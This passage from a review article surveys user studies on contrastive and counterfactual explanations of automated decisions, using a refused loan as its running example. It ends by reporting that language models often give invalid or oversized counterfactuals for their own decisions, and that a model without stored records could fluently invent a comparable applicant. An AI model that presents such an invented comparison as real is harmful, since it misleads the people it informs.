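Three scenarios departed from this pattern. For the late arrival, participants rated the own-past contrast, which cited last night's snow, about as highly as the complete explanation. For the heart warning, they rated the other-person contrast about as highly as the complete explanation. For the refused loan, participants liked the complete explanation less than people in the other scenarios did. They liked the counterfactual explanation and the other-person contrast most. Maria's case is closest to the loan scenario, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for her bank.

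### What participants wrote about comparison

Participants also explained their rankings in their own words, and 77 of them (11%) wrote about comparison. The researchers report six groups among these 77, totaling 68 people.

| View expressed | People | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes all comparisons | 13 | Complete | Own-past contrast |
| Dislikes comparison with others | 14 | Counterfactual | Own-past contrast |
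| Dislikes comparison with similar others | 14 | Complete | Other-person contrast |
| Likes comparison with typical or similar others | 17 | Full similar-case | Brief similar-case |
| Likes comparison with others who got the opposite outcome | 6 | Other-person contrast | Counterfactual |
| Likes comparison with their own earlier condition | 4 | Own-past contrast | Complete |

The largest group favoured the two similar-case forms, even though one of them came last overall. An average can therefore hide a minority who want what most people reject. The 13 people who disliked all comparisons still ranked the own-past contrast second, perhaps because it didn't feel like being compared with anyone. But these groups are tiny and include only people who happened to bring up the subject.

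Far more participants (524, or 75%) mentioned general qualities. The most common words were "easy" (126 times) and "clear" (66 times). Most people seem to have judged the explanations more by how much and how easily they could learn from them than by the form of comparison.

Another 135 people mentioned particular features. In the loan scenario, 17 comments cited employment and 17 cited income, and one person wrote that nothing mattered except the applicant's lack of a job. The counterfactual explanation in that scenario named exactly these two features, while the brief similar-case explanation named neither. The counterfactual may therefore have been popular because it gave the cause people already believed in, regardless of its form. Five participants in the loan scenario and 27 in the film scenarios objected to demographic details such as gender, marital status and age, which similar-case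 explanations are especially likely to include.

### Effort, ability and decision style

The survey also measured cognitive load, the mental effort of taking in information. Participants ranked the explanations by how easily they could tell important information from unimportant, and by how much each improved their understanding of the decision. The complete explanation did worse than four of the other forms on ease but better than all of them on understanding (p < 0.001 in each case). People apparently accepted some extra effort to get more reasons. The counterfactual explanation did particularly well on ease.

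Ahn and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate what led people to put a form in their top two. The strongest predictor was how much they felt it improved their understanding. This is less informative than it sounds, because one of the model's outcomes, whether the explanation helped people understand why the system made the decision, is nearly the same as the predictor.

The model also included five styles of decision-making: rational, intuitive, avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. Their effects were mostly indirect. For example, people who avoided decisions felt slightly less able to make sense of the information (a standardised effect of −0.11), and people who felt less able were slightly more likely to find the brief similar-case explanation useful (−0.10). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.01, which is far too small for a bank to use when choosing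 explanations for indecisive customers. Education had a more direct effect, as more educated people found the complete explanation more understandable.

Asking people about the decision itself may work better than testing their personality. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a method that has each person choose between pairs of counterfactuals and learns from those choices how much they care about each feature. The method predicted with 84% accuracy which counterfactuals people would prefer, and matched their preferences 34% better than standard measures such as the size of the change. Maria's bank could ask her whether she would rather pay off debt or wait.

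### Weaknesses of the survey

The forms differ in length, which makes the overall ranking hard to interpret. The full similar-case explanation beat the brief one on every measure, which suggests that people wanted more information. But two short forms did best in the loan scenario, so length cannot be the only influence.

The similar-case explanations may also have ranked lower because the loan customer presented as similar had a much lower credit score than the applicant. In Zhang and colleagues' research on house prices and salaries, people preferred closer examples and considered distant ones less reliable. They were even willing to consider a close imaginary case over a distant real one, though they trusted it somewhat less.

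Rankings show which explanation people liked more, but not by how much, or whether any would have satisfied them. Participants said how understandable each explanation was, but nobody checked what they had understood. The decisions were also imaginary. Jane, the loan applicant, was a retiree, while more than three quarters of the participants were under 55. Someone who has actually been refused a loan may care more about getting the next one.

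The paper's discussion states that contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive situations and in comparisons between winning and losing, but its results suggest the opposite. The own-past contrast matched the complete explanation for the late arrival, and the researchers call it "particularly applicable to highly time-sensitive situations". Two contrastive forms did best for the loan, which was the researchers' example of a win or a loss. The results are more reliable than the discussion here, because the discussion offers no further data for its claim.

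### When a decision is surprising

People seem to welcome contrast most when a decision isn't what they expected. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues tested this in *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (2023), using decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about a case. In their first experiment, 41 people played the director of a childcare centre and 42 played a sales representative at a telecoms company. They read about a family or a customer, saw how common each outcome was for people with similar details, and guessed what would happen. Then they learned the model's prediction and compared two explanations of it.

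The basic explanation listed the facts that led the tree to its prediction. The contrastive one started with what someone might have expected, then explained why the model predicted something else. For example, children who already have good childcare are usually much more likely to go on the waiting list than to get a priority place. But the model had learned that these children almost always get priority if their health is average and their parents' work situation is challenging.

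In the childcare cases, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in 112 of 205 judgments and the basic one in 45. In the telecoms cases, 117 of 252 judgments favored the contrastive explanation and 78 the basic one. In the remaining judgments, participants liked both or neither. The telecoms participants preferred the contrastive explanation only when the prediction contradicted their own guess.

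The childcare participants preferred the contrastive explanation whether or not they had guessed correctly, but the surprise of a wrong guess lowered their ratings of the basic one. On a five-point scale of how well the explanation helped them understand the model's reasoning, the contrastive version scored 3.61 in both cases. The basic version scored 3.20 after a correct guess and 2.66 after a wrong one. After correct guesses, participants were more likely to find irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the contrastive version.

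Length is a problem here too, but in the opposite direction. The contrastive explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29, because each contrastive explanation included the basic one. Participants may have preferred the contrastive explanations because they were longer. However, participants had no clear preference for one type of contrastive explanation, which explained only why a particular feature had not affected an unsurprising prediction. They chose it 8 times against 6 in the childcare cases and 14 against 20 in the telecoms cases. The extra words evidently helped most when they explained an unexpected outcome.

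Surprise could also explain some of the results for the refused loan, since the scenario describes Jane as surprised. But Ahn and colleagues gave everyone in that scenario the same story, so their data can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the loan.

### When the foil is the right one

A contrastive explanation can be accurate but answer a question the user didn't ask. Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses to a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read three scenarios for each machine. Depending on their group, they saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, all participants directly compared the full and contrastive wordings.

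Participants preferred the contrastive answer both when the robot fetched the ingredients and when it mixed them by hand. In the mixing scenario, the contrastive answer was that the robot had no mixer. The full answer added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which participants already knew.

But they preferred the full answer when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. In the scenarios Winikoff published with the study, the contrastive answer was "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake in the air, but someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed the full answer, which mentioned that the first side was ready. Participants also preferred the full answer when a drone with a low battery headed for a charging station, and had no significant preference in the other two drone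 scenarios. Winikoff suggests that the wrong foil may explain the spatula result and recommends letting users state their own.

*A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) let users choose an alternative to compare with a recommended plan. The software planned a week of laundry, dishwashing and car charging for two fictional householders at the lowest energy cost. One group of 63 people could ask what would happen if an appliance ran at other times. The software then made a new plan with those times and showed it beside the original, with the difference in cost. Another 65 people saw only the recommended plan. Both groups rated the plans from 1 to 7.

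| Rating | Householder | With contrasts | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | 0.033 |
| Satisfaction | Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | 0.010 |
| Helpfulness | Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | 0.029 |
| Helpfulness | Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | 0.076 |
| Ease of understanding | Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
| Ease of understanding | Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |

All six differences favour contrast, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the one for satisfaction with Bob's plan below 0.05. The comparison group also received no explanation, so the experiment can't show that a contrast is better than a list of reasons.

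People who received contrasts had to ask at least five questions for each householder, and their median time was 55 minutes, compared with 15 for the others. They may have become more satisfied because they spent longer with the plans or because they could try out alternatives. Two participants still asked for the AI's logic or the reasoning behind its choices, which a comparison of costs doesn't provide.

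### When people want a different result

Counterfactual explanations are more useful to people who want to change an outcome than to people who are merely curious about it. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes from automated homes and offices. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. No option won overall. Participants ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often, but they also ranked it last more often.

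Participants preferred causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation suggested something they could do. In one scene, the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual explanation was that they would have been at full brightness if a device had been connected to the projector. In another, a door was locked because it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual explanation was that it would have been open if it were not before 8:30. This gave the same information in a clumsier way, and participants could not act on it because they could not change the time.

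Wording probably affected the rankings more generally. On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of the causal explanations 4.24 and that of the counterfactual ones 2.94, but they rated the content almost equally, at 3.53 and 3.65. Better-written counterfactuals might therefore have ranked higher.

Trapp and colleagues had also asked participants beforehand what kinds of explanation they liked. Those who wanted short explanations or solutions tended to choose counterfactuals, while those who wanted long explanations or reasons tended to choose causal ones. These patterns make sense, but the study had only 17 participants, all recruited through personal contacts, and two or three people could produce a pattern in a group that small.

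A second, larger experiment by Maruf and colleagues supports the same idea. They asked 89 participants to imagine being patients after a model had predicted their risk of heart disease. One patient wanted to understand the prediction, another wanted to change it and a third wanted to keep it. Participants then chose at least three of six follow-up questions.

The question of what would lead to a different prediction ranked first when participants wanted to understand or change the prediction, and second when they wanted to keep it. Participants who wanted to change the prediction rated the answer to this question 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness and the basic explanation 5.12. When they wanted to understand the prediction, the scores were 6.05 and 5.90, which was not a significant difference. Each goal was paired with a different patient, so the patients' details could explain some of the effect.

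Without such a goal, any advantage for counterfactuals may be small. In one experiment in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants judged counterfactual explanations somewhat more helpful than causal ones, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Familiarity had a clearer effect, as participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful when they knew something about the subject.

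High stakes could also increase the appeal of contrast. Participants in the survey by Ahn and colleagues considered the loan, the heart warning and the late arrival more serious and more urgent than the film recommendations, and contrasts did well in all three. But all three were also bad news, which could explain the result instead. The unwelcome film recommendation was bad news with little at stake, and participants were still slightly more likely to put the own-past contrast in their top two. Bad news may therefore matter more than high stakes. The evidence is thin, but it fits Kenny and Huang's finding that counterfactuals are more useful for unfavourable outcomes.

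### What people are choosing between

Preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. Winikoff found that people who received contrastive answers had more trust than people who received full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Yet in the spatula and charging scenarios, participants who compared the wordings directly preferred the full answer. In those two scenarios, people who received only the full answer were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who received no explanation (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012).

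The explanation that people choose from a set may therefore not be the one that works best when they see it alone. Similarly, Binns and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected people's judgments of fairness much more when they saw several types together. Maria will probably get only one letter from her bank, so rankings could exaggerate how much the type of explanation would matter to her.

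Preferences also depend on what the contrast replaces. In the survey by Ahn and colleagues, anyone who chose a short contrast gave up the other reasons for the decision. In the first experiment by Maruf and colleagues, the contrastive explanation kept all the reasons in the basic one and added a comparison. Winikoff's participants preferred to leave out the extra reasons when these were obvious, but not when the reasons included something participants needed to know.

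The simplest interpretation of these results is that people prefer a contrast that adds to the reasons for a decision over one that replaces them. Maria's bank could tell her how many points she got for each feature, then add that a debt of $2,000 would have brought her score to 40. None of these experiments compared that combination with a complete explanation of the same length, so people might value the extra information just as much without the contrast.

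## Do comparisons help people understand and decide better?

People can prefer an explanation without learning much from it, so some researchers test what people can do after reading one. An explanation could help with at least four things:

- Predicting the system. A friend of Maria's earns $70,000, has 2 years in the job and owes $1,000. If Maria understands the bank's formula, she can tell that the friend would score 42 and get a loan.
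- Changing a result. Maria may be unable to predict decisions about other people but still know which changes would get her own loan approved.
- Deciding with the system's help. A loan officer who sees the formula's verdict and an explanation may make better decisions, especially if the explanation reveals when the formula has misjudged someone.
- Deciding without it. The loan officer may also learn to judge applicants better when the software is unavailable.

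Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A loan officer who always copied the formula's answers would decide well whenever the formula was right, but might learn nothing about lending.

### Single figures and ranges

Most counterfactual explanations give a single set of figures. The bank could tell Maria that she would get the loan with an income of $68,000 and 4 years in the job, which would bring her to exactly 40 points. But she wouldn't know whether she would still get it if her debt also changed. The bank could give ranges instead: an income of $68,000 to $76,000, 4 to 5 years in the job and a debt of $8,000 to $10,000. Even the worst combination within these ranges scores 40, so any combination would get her the loan.

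VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared explanations that give single figures with explanations that give ranges, in a study of 252 American adults. They trained a model on loan data and showed each participant a series of refused applications with explanations. Half the groups saw single figures and half saw ranges, presented in a table, in a sentence or on number lines. Participants then answered 12 questions, with a bonus for correct answers. Some questions asked which of three changes would be most likely to get an application approved, and others asked what the model would decide on a new application. The rest asked which feature of an approved application would be most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

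People who saw ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single figures. They did clearly better on all three kinds of question. Whether people saw number lines or read sentences made no significant difference to their understanding, but those who saw number lines finished in about 6 minutes, compared with about 8 for those who read sentences.

Participants' comments suggest why single figures caused trouble. Of the 125 people who saw them, 45 said they judged a new application by how close it was to the suggested one. Closeness is a poor guide near a pass mark, where a tiny shortfall means refusal.

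Ranges had a built-in advantage in this test because participants could see the explanation while they answered. They could often find the answer by checking whether the new figures fell within the ranges. Such checking is useful to someone planning another application, but it doesn't show that participants could predict decisions without seeing the explanation. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether single figures are better than no explanation.

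In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw a feature attribution, a single-figure counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less.

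In the first stage, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price of 20 houses. On a standardised scale, ranges reduced their errors by 0.164 compared with no explanation, single figures by 0.123 and feature attributions by 0.097. Only the reduction for ranges was statistically significant. The study therefore did not confirm earlier findings that single-figure counterfactuals help people, although the reduction for single figures was close to significant (p = 0.079).

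The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes ranges as clearly superior. The group given ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations, while the other two groups narrowly failed to. This is weak evidence that ranges are better than the other two kinds.

The second stage is the more direct test of whether people understood the model. Participants saw another 20 houses without the AI's predictions, had to guess what the AI would predict, and got feedback after each guess. No group did significantly better than any other.

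In the last stage, participants chose whether to submit their own estimate or the AI's. People who had seen ranges chose the AI's more often than those who had seen no explanation, though not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own estimates. Ranges may therefore have improved the estimates in the first stage by persuading people to stay closer to the AI's figure. Doing so could be harmful with an inaccurate model, but the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy.

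### Better and worse alternatives

A counterfactual can describe a better result, as Maria's do, or a worse one. For example, the bank could tell the approved applicant with 6 years in the job that it would have refused the application if the debt had been $15,000. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) tested which kind teaches people more.

The study's 158 participants played a game in which they fed a group of aliens over 12 rounds. In each round they chose up to six of each of five plants, and a model calculated how many aliens the group gained or lost. The aliens thrived on one plant, but only if the meal also included one or two of another. Participants had to discover this rule.

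After every second round, one group saw a slightly different meal that would have produced a better result, and another saw one that would have produced a worse result. A third group saw one of each. The fourth saw only an overview of its own past choices.

From the fourth round onwards, players who saw better alternatives had significantly more aliens than players who saw no explanations. They were also ahead of players who saw worse alternatives from the seventh round, and of those who saw both kinds from the eighth. Players who saw worse alternatives did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanations. Seeing both kinds helped only towards the end.

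The researchers suggest that better alternatives worked because they matched the players' goal of improving. A simpler possibility is that a better alternative gives players a meal they can copy in the next round, whereas a worse one only shows them what to avoid. Copying would increase the number of aliens even if players didn't know why the meal worked.

A test after the game partly answers this objection. Players identified which plants mattered and which didn't, and were scored out of 10. Those who had seen better alternatives averaged 6.6, and those who had seen worse ones averaged 5.2, a significant difference. But the group without explanations averaged 6.7. Many in that group had answered "I do not know", and the researchers left those answers out, so the average may mostly reflect the players who had worked out the rule. The test shows that players learned more from better alternatives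 than from worse ones, but it doesn't show that they learned more than they would have by playing without explanations.

Describing a worse alternative may be useful for other purposes. Kuhl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people decided whether they would drive after drinking or handle an unknown chemical. Participants' decisions matched a model's predictions better after explanations that described a worse alternative. This finding was incidental, but it makes sense for people who want to avoid harm. In the alien game, by contrast, a bad choice had little consequence for players.

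None of these experiments tested an own-past contrast. The closest case was the players without explanations, who saw only their own earlier choices and results and improved the least. But an own-past contrast would also have identified which difference between two meals caused the difference in results. Researchers developed explanations of changing predictions for patients but mostly tested them on models, and Chun and colleagues measured whether comparisons with the past seemed fair. These studies don't show whether hearing about last year's application would help Maria get her next loan.

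### Rules and examples

A contrast can also be a rule or an example from the past. A rule states where the boundary lies, such as "we refuse people with your income and job record if they owe more than $2,000". Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules and examples in *Evaluating XAI*, for a system that advises people managing their own diabetes.

*Evaluating XAI* predicted that rules would work better than examples because rules state explicitly where the system's advice changes. People who read rules were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict what the system would advise next. Röber and colleagues found the same gap five years later with different explanations and a different task. Knowing what decided one case seems to give people little help in predicting new ones.

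Newer studies have compared similar styles without repeating the diabetes experiment. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested feature importance, rules and counterfactuals as explanations for software that predicts the outcome of a business process. Counterfactuals improved performance on the task but did worse on satisfaction and simplicity, while rules offered a better balance. None of the three styles significantly changed how confident people were in their decisions.

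Examples can mislead people when the system is wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) summarises two experiments from 2023. In one, examples helped people predict incomes more accurately than they did without AI, as long as the AI was right. In the other, on stock trading, people were more likely to follow a confident but mistaken AI if it gave examples than if it gave rules or listed features. A loan officer who read about several similar borrowers might find it just as hard to reject the formula's decision.

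Contrastive explanations may also help people judge who is responsible for an outcome. Winikoff cites research on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. In that research, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary ones, but people who read them were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### Learning from a likely mistake

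Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether people keep any skill once they no longer have the AI's help. Their method predicts the answer a person would probably give and explains why the AI's answer is better. The predicted answer serves as the foil, so nobody has to state one.

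Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommended pilates for her. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity, and didn't mention resistance training.

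The system produces a contrast in four steps:

1. It scores each exercise on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's rankings, and recommends the exercise with the highest total.
2. It scores the exercises again with weights learned from laypeople's unaided choices. The highest-scoring exercise that differs from the recommendation becomes the foil.
3. It compares the two exercises on each criterion and drops the criteria on which they are equal.
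4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the remaining differences into sentences and adds background facts, such as that pilates stretches the muscles.

The third step uses this calculation:

difference = expert's weight × (match of the recommended exercise − match of the foil)

A positive difference supports the recommendation, and a negative one supports the foil. For Natalie, flexibility favours pilates and muscle building favours resistance training.

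The researchers analysed results from 628 people in five groups. Everyone first chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 more with whatever help their group received, and finally for another five without help. The AI was right in 10 of the 14 cases. One group saw contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative, while people in another had to choose before seeing a contrast with their own answer.

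| Group | Correct answers afterwards, without AI | How often people followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

The middle column accounts for how well people did before the AI helped them. People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), a small to moderate effect. One-sided explanations did not significantly improve learning compared with no AI.

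Learning more did not make people significantly less accurate while they had the AI's help. They chose correctly 56% of the time with the predicted contrast and 58% with the one-sided explanation, compared with roughly 30% on their own. But accepting every recommendation would have given them 71%, so they also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

Contrasts did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who faced the same cases alone. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was also wrong and usually less appealing. People were therefore given reasons to prefer one wrong choice over another. A contrast with the correct answer might have helped, but if the system could have identified that answer, it would have recommended it.

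It is less certain that predicting the person's answer improved learning. People learned somewhat less from contrasts with a random exercise, which looked the same on screen, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). A random exercise was often a reasonable choice, so it may have been a fairly good foil. People also learned about as much from a contrast with the predicted answer as from one with their own.

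People with a strong habit of considering other viewpoints benefited more from seeing the predicted contrast. They scored 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for those with a weaker habit.

The researchers removed people with near-random scores only from the groups that had AI help, which may have made those groups look better than the group without AI. The comparison between contrasts and one-sided explanations is more reliable because the researchers applied the same exclusion rule to both groups. The final test came right after the practice, so it shows that people could use what they had learned without the AI, but not that they would remember it a month later.

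The method is also a poor fit for Maria's refusal. Buçinca and colleagues expect it to be most valuable when there are several options and the foil isn't obvious. For example, a loan officer choosing among five kinds of loan could learn from it why the one most colleagues would pick is wrong for a particular customer.

### Feeling informed and being informed

People's impressions often did not match these results. In the exercise experiment, people felt about equally competent with one-sided explanations and with predicted contrasts, although they learned more from the contrasts. Those who had to answer first felt less competent but did not learn significantly less. Across all the groups with AI help, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. People who felt closer to the AI and trusted it more were more accurate overall but also followed more of its wrong advice.

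In the alien game, too, players who saw better alternatives did best but rated their feedback no higher than the others did. In *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), an AIhub interview, Kuhl describes this as one of the study's surprises, especially because even players without explanations gave similar ratings.

People might understand more if they could control the comparison themselves, for example by telling the bank which features to leave alone. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested this in a laboratory in Karlsruhe with 64 students, most of whom knew little about explainable AI. The students spent 30 minutes working out how a model classified cases described only by features labelled A to E. Three of the features affected the outcome and two did not.

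All the students could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. For one group, the settings that produced them never changed. For another, the software changed the settings at random each time. The third group could use sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own control |
|---|---|---|---|
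| Measured understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but didn't understand the model any better. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating. Students with fixed settings thought they understood the algorithm best, although their test scores were not significantly higher.

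Kölmel and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complex system. If so, the students with fixed settings were overconfident because they had seen less of what the software could do. But the students with sliders may have learned just as much about the model and underestimated their understanding because they struggled with the controls. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It was also small, with just over 20 people in each group, and most students scored well on a fairly easy test, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of control.

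The mismatch matters for studies that measure only opinions. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people who supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system generally found contrastive explanations effective and satisfactory, though their answers also suggested a heavier workload. One participant thought contrasts could shorten reaction times when several ships were nearby. This is plausible, but testing it would require timing the supervisors.

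In the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, people's sense of how well they understood did match their results. Those who saw ranges rated their understanding at 18.3 out of 25, compared with 13.5 for those who saw single figures, and their results were also better. They answered more confidently too. The researchers had hoped that confidence would accompany better understanding, because someone who is confident but wrong may spend months making changes that don't lead to a loan.

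Even there, self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in test scores. To find out whether its letter had worked, Maria's bank would learn more by asking her which of three changes would get her the loan than by asking whether she understood it.

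## Can a language model explain its own decisions by comparison?

If the bank keeps its formula, software can calculate the comparison for Maria's explanation, and a language model only has to put it into words. Anyone with the bank's calculation can check the text against it. If the bank instead asks the language model to decide on the loan, there is no formula to calculate from. The model then has to explain its own decision, and only an experiment can show whether that explanation is right.

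### Putting a calculated comparison into words

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, describe software that answers users' questions about another system's predictions. It works in three stages:

1. A language model, Llama 3, translates the question into a form that a program can read. It picks out the features the question mentions and chooses one of five types of explanation, including contrastive, counterfactual and case-based.
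2. The software runs an existing method that suits this type, such as DiCE for a counterfactual explanation or SHAP for a contrastive one.
3. A language model retrieves the relevant results and writes an answer that follows a template.

If Maria asked how much less she would have to owe, the first stage should choose a counterfactual explanation about debt, the second should arrive at $2,000, and the third should write the sentence. The system could answer a contrastive question less well, because SHAP compares a case with the reference the software supplies, which may not be the outcome the user had in mind.

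The researchers tested the software on a diabetes model. The question in their worked example is about a prediction that a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18 has diabetes. The software answers that no records fully match, which is unsurprising because all 768 records describe women. It then gives two rules: a BMI of 32.25 or less means no diabetes, and a BMI above 37.05 means diabetes. By the first rule the man shouldn't have diabetes, so the answer contradicts the prediction it is meant to explain, and the text doesn't mention this.

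The written explanations also appear to need checking, since they scored 25% for faithfulness to the results the language model was given. The 70% faithfulness reported in the abstract is for SHAP's feature attributions. A bank could catch some of the errors in a letter by having a program compare every figure in it with the calculation.

Twenty students and researchers who work with AI also rated the explanations. About 87% wanted to know what the AI would have done in different circumstances, and the same share wanted to know why it hadn't made a different decision. Only a third liked using the system to make decisions. These percentages count neutral answers as positive, so they overstate both curiosity and satisfaction.

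### Letting a conversation reveal the foil

The writer of a printed notice has to guess what Maria has in mind, but in a conversation she can reveal it. If she adds that she got a loan last year, the software can compare her current application with last year's. If she says she expected at least a smaller loan, it can reply that the amount made no difference. If she asks only "why?", it can prompt her for the result she expected.

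Asking the user which foil they have in mind is safer than guessing, since the language models in Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment often missed the foil that most people chose. Asking might also have helped Winikoff's pancake robot, whose answer about the spatula may have used the wrong foil. MetaExplainer works out the type of explanation from only one question. Chari and colleagues describe repeated sessions with users as a natural next step, so their results don't show how much a longer conversation would help.

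### Testing a self-written counterfactual

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that happens to approve and refuse exactly the same people. The model refuses Maria. The bank asks it what change would have got her the loan, makes that change to her application and runs the model again.

| The model's suggestion | Decision on the changed application | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
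| Owe $6,000 | Refused | The explanation is false |
| Owe $2,000 | Approved | The explanation is true, and a smaller cut in debt would not have been enough |
| Owe nothing and earn $150,000 | Approved | The explanation is true but almost useless |

Researchers call a model's counterfactual for its own decision valid if it flips the decision, and minimal if no smaller change would. Testing whether it flips the decision requires running the model on the counterfactual in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that models' answers depend heavily on whether the original answer and the request for a counterfactual are still in the conversation. In its example, a model rewrote a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, then solved the new problem and got 26.

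To judge whether a change is minimal, researchers need to know exactly where the model's decisions flip. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tasks simple enough to map completely. In one task, seven models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations of age and education. They did the same for house prices and heart disease.

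When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one but changed far too much. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, gave a valid counterfactual every time, but it went further than necessary by an average of 16% of the full range of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked how a house would have to differ for o3 to value it at over $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data 46% of the time.

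When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task. A bank that asked for the smallest change could therefore send Maria a target that wouldn't get her the loan.

In these failures, the models seem to have had trouble predicting their own answers. Arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, at least for the stronger models, because o3 always identified which of four houses was closest to the original. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote out before answering. The reasoning often referred to the decisions of some other model and never addressed whether the change would flip DeepSeek-R1's own decision. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

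Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and a small Llama model whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops. When the models explained themselves by changing whole fields, such as the camera's name, 63% to 81% of their counterfactuals flipped the decision. Methods that search for a change by running the model repeatedly flipped it 82% to 100% of the time. The researchers didn't measure whether the changes were minimal.

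A self-explanation can still help narrow the search. The same researchers built a hybrid method that first asks the model which features mattered, then tests changes to only those features. It did about as well as the full search with a fraction of the computation.

Size makes a large difference among smaller and older models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on short texts, including film reviews that each model had to edit so that it would reverse its own verdict. The smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across the study's two tasks, success rose by about 12 percentage points each time model size doubled.

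Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The tasks may explain the difference. Changing "dull" to "engaging" will usually turn a bad review into a good one, whereas a minimal change to a loan application has to move it just past a threshold.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had models name the most important words before editing them. The edits then tended to be smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as relevant, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits were not reliably better at changing the verdict, so the explanations were no more faithful.

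### Real records and invented ones

A language model needs stored records to compare Maria with another applicant or with her own past. Without them, it could still write fluently about "an applicant like you", and Maria couldn't tell that no such person existed.

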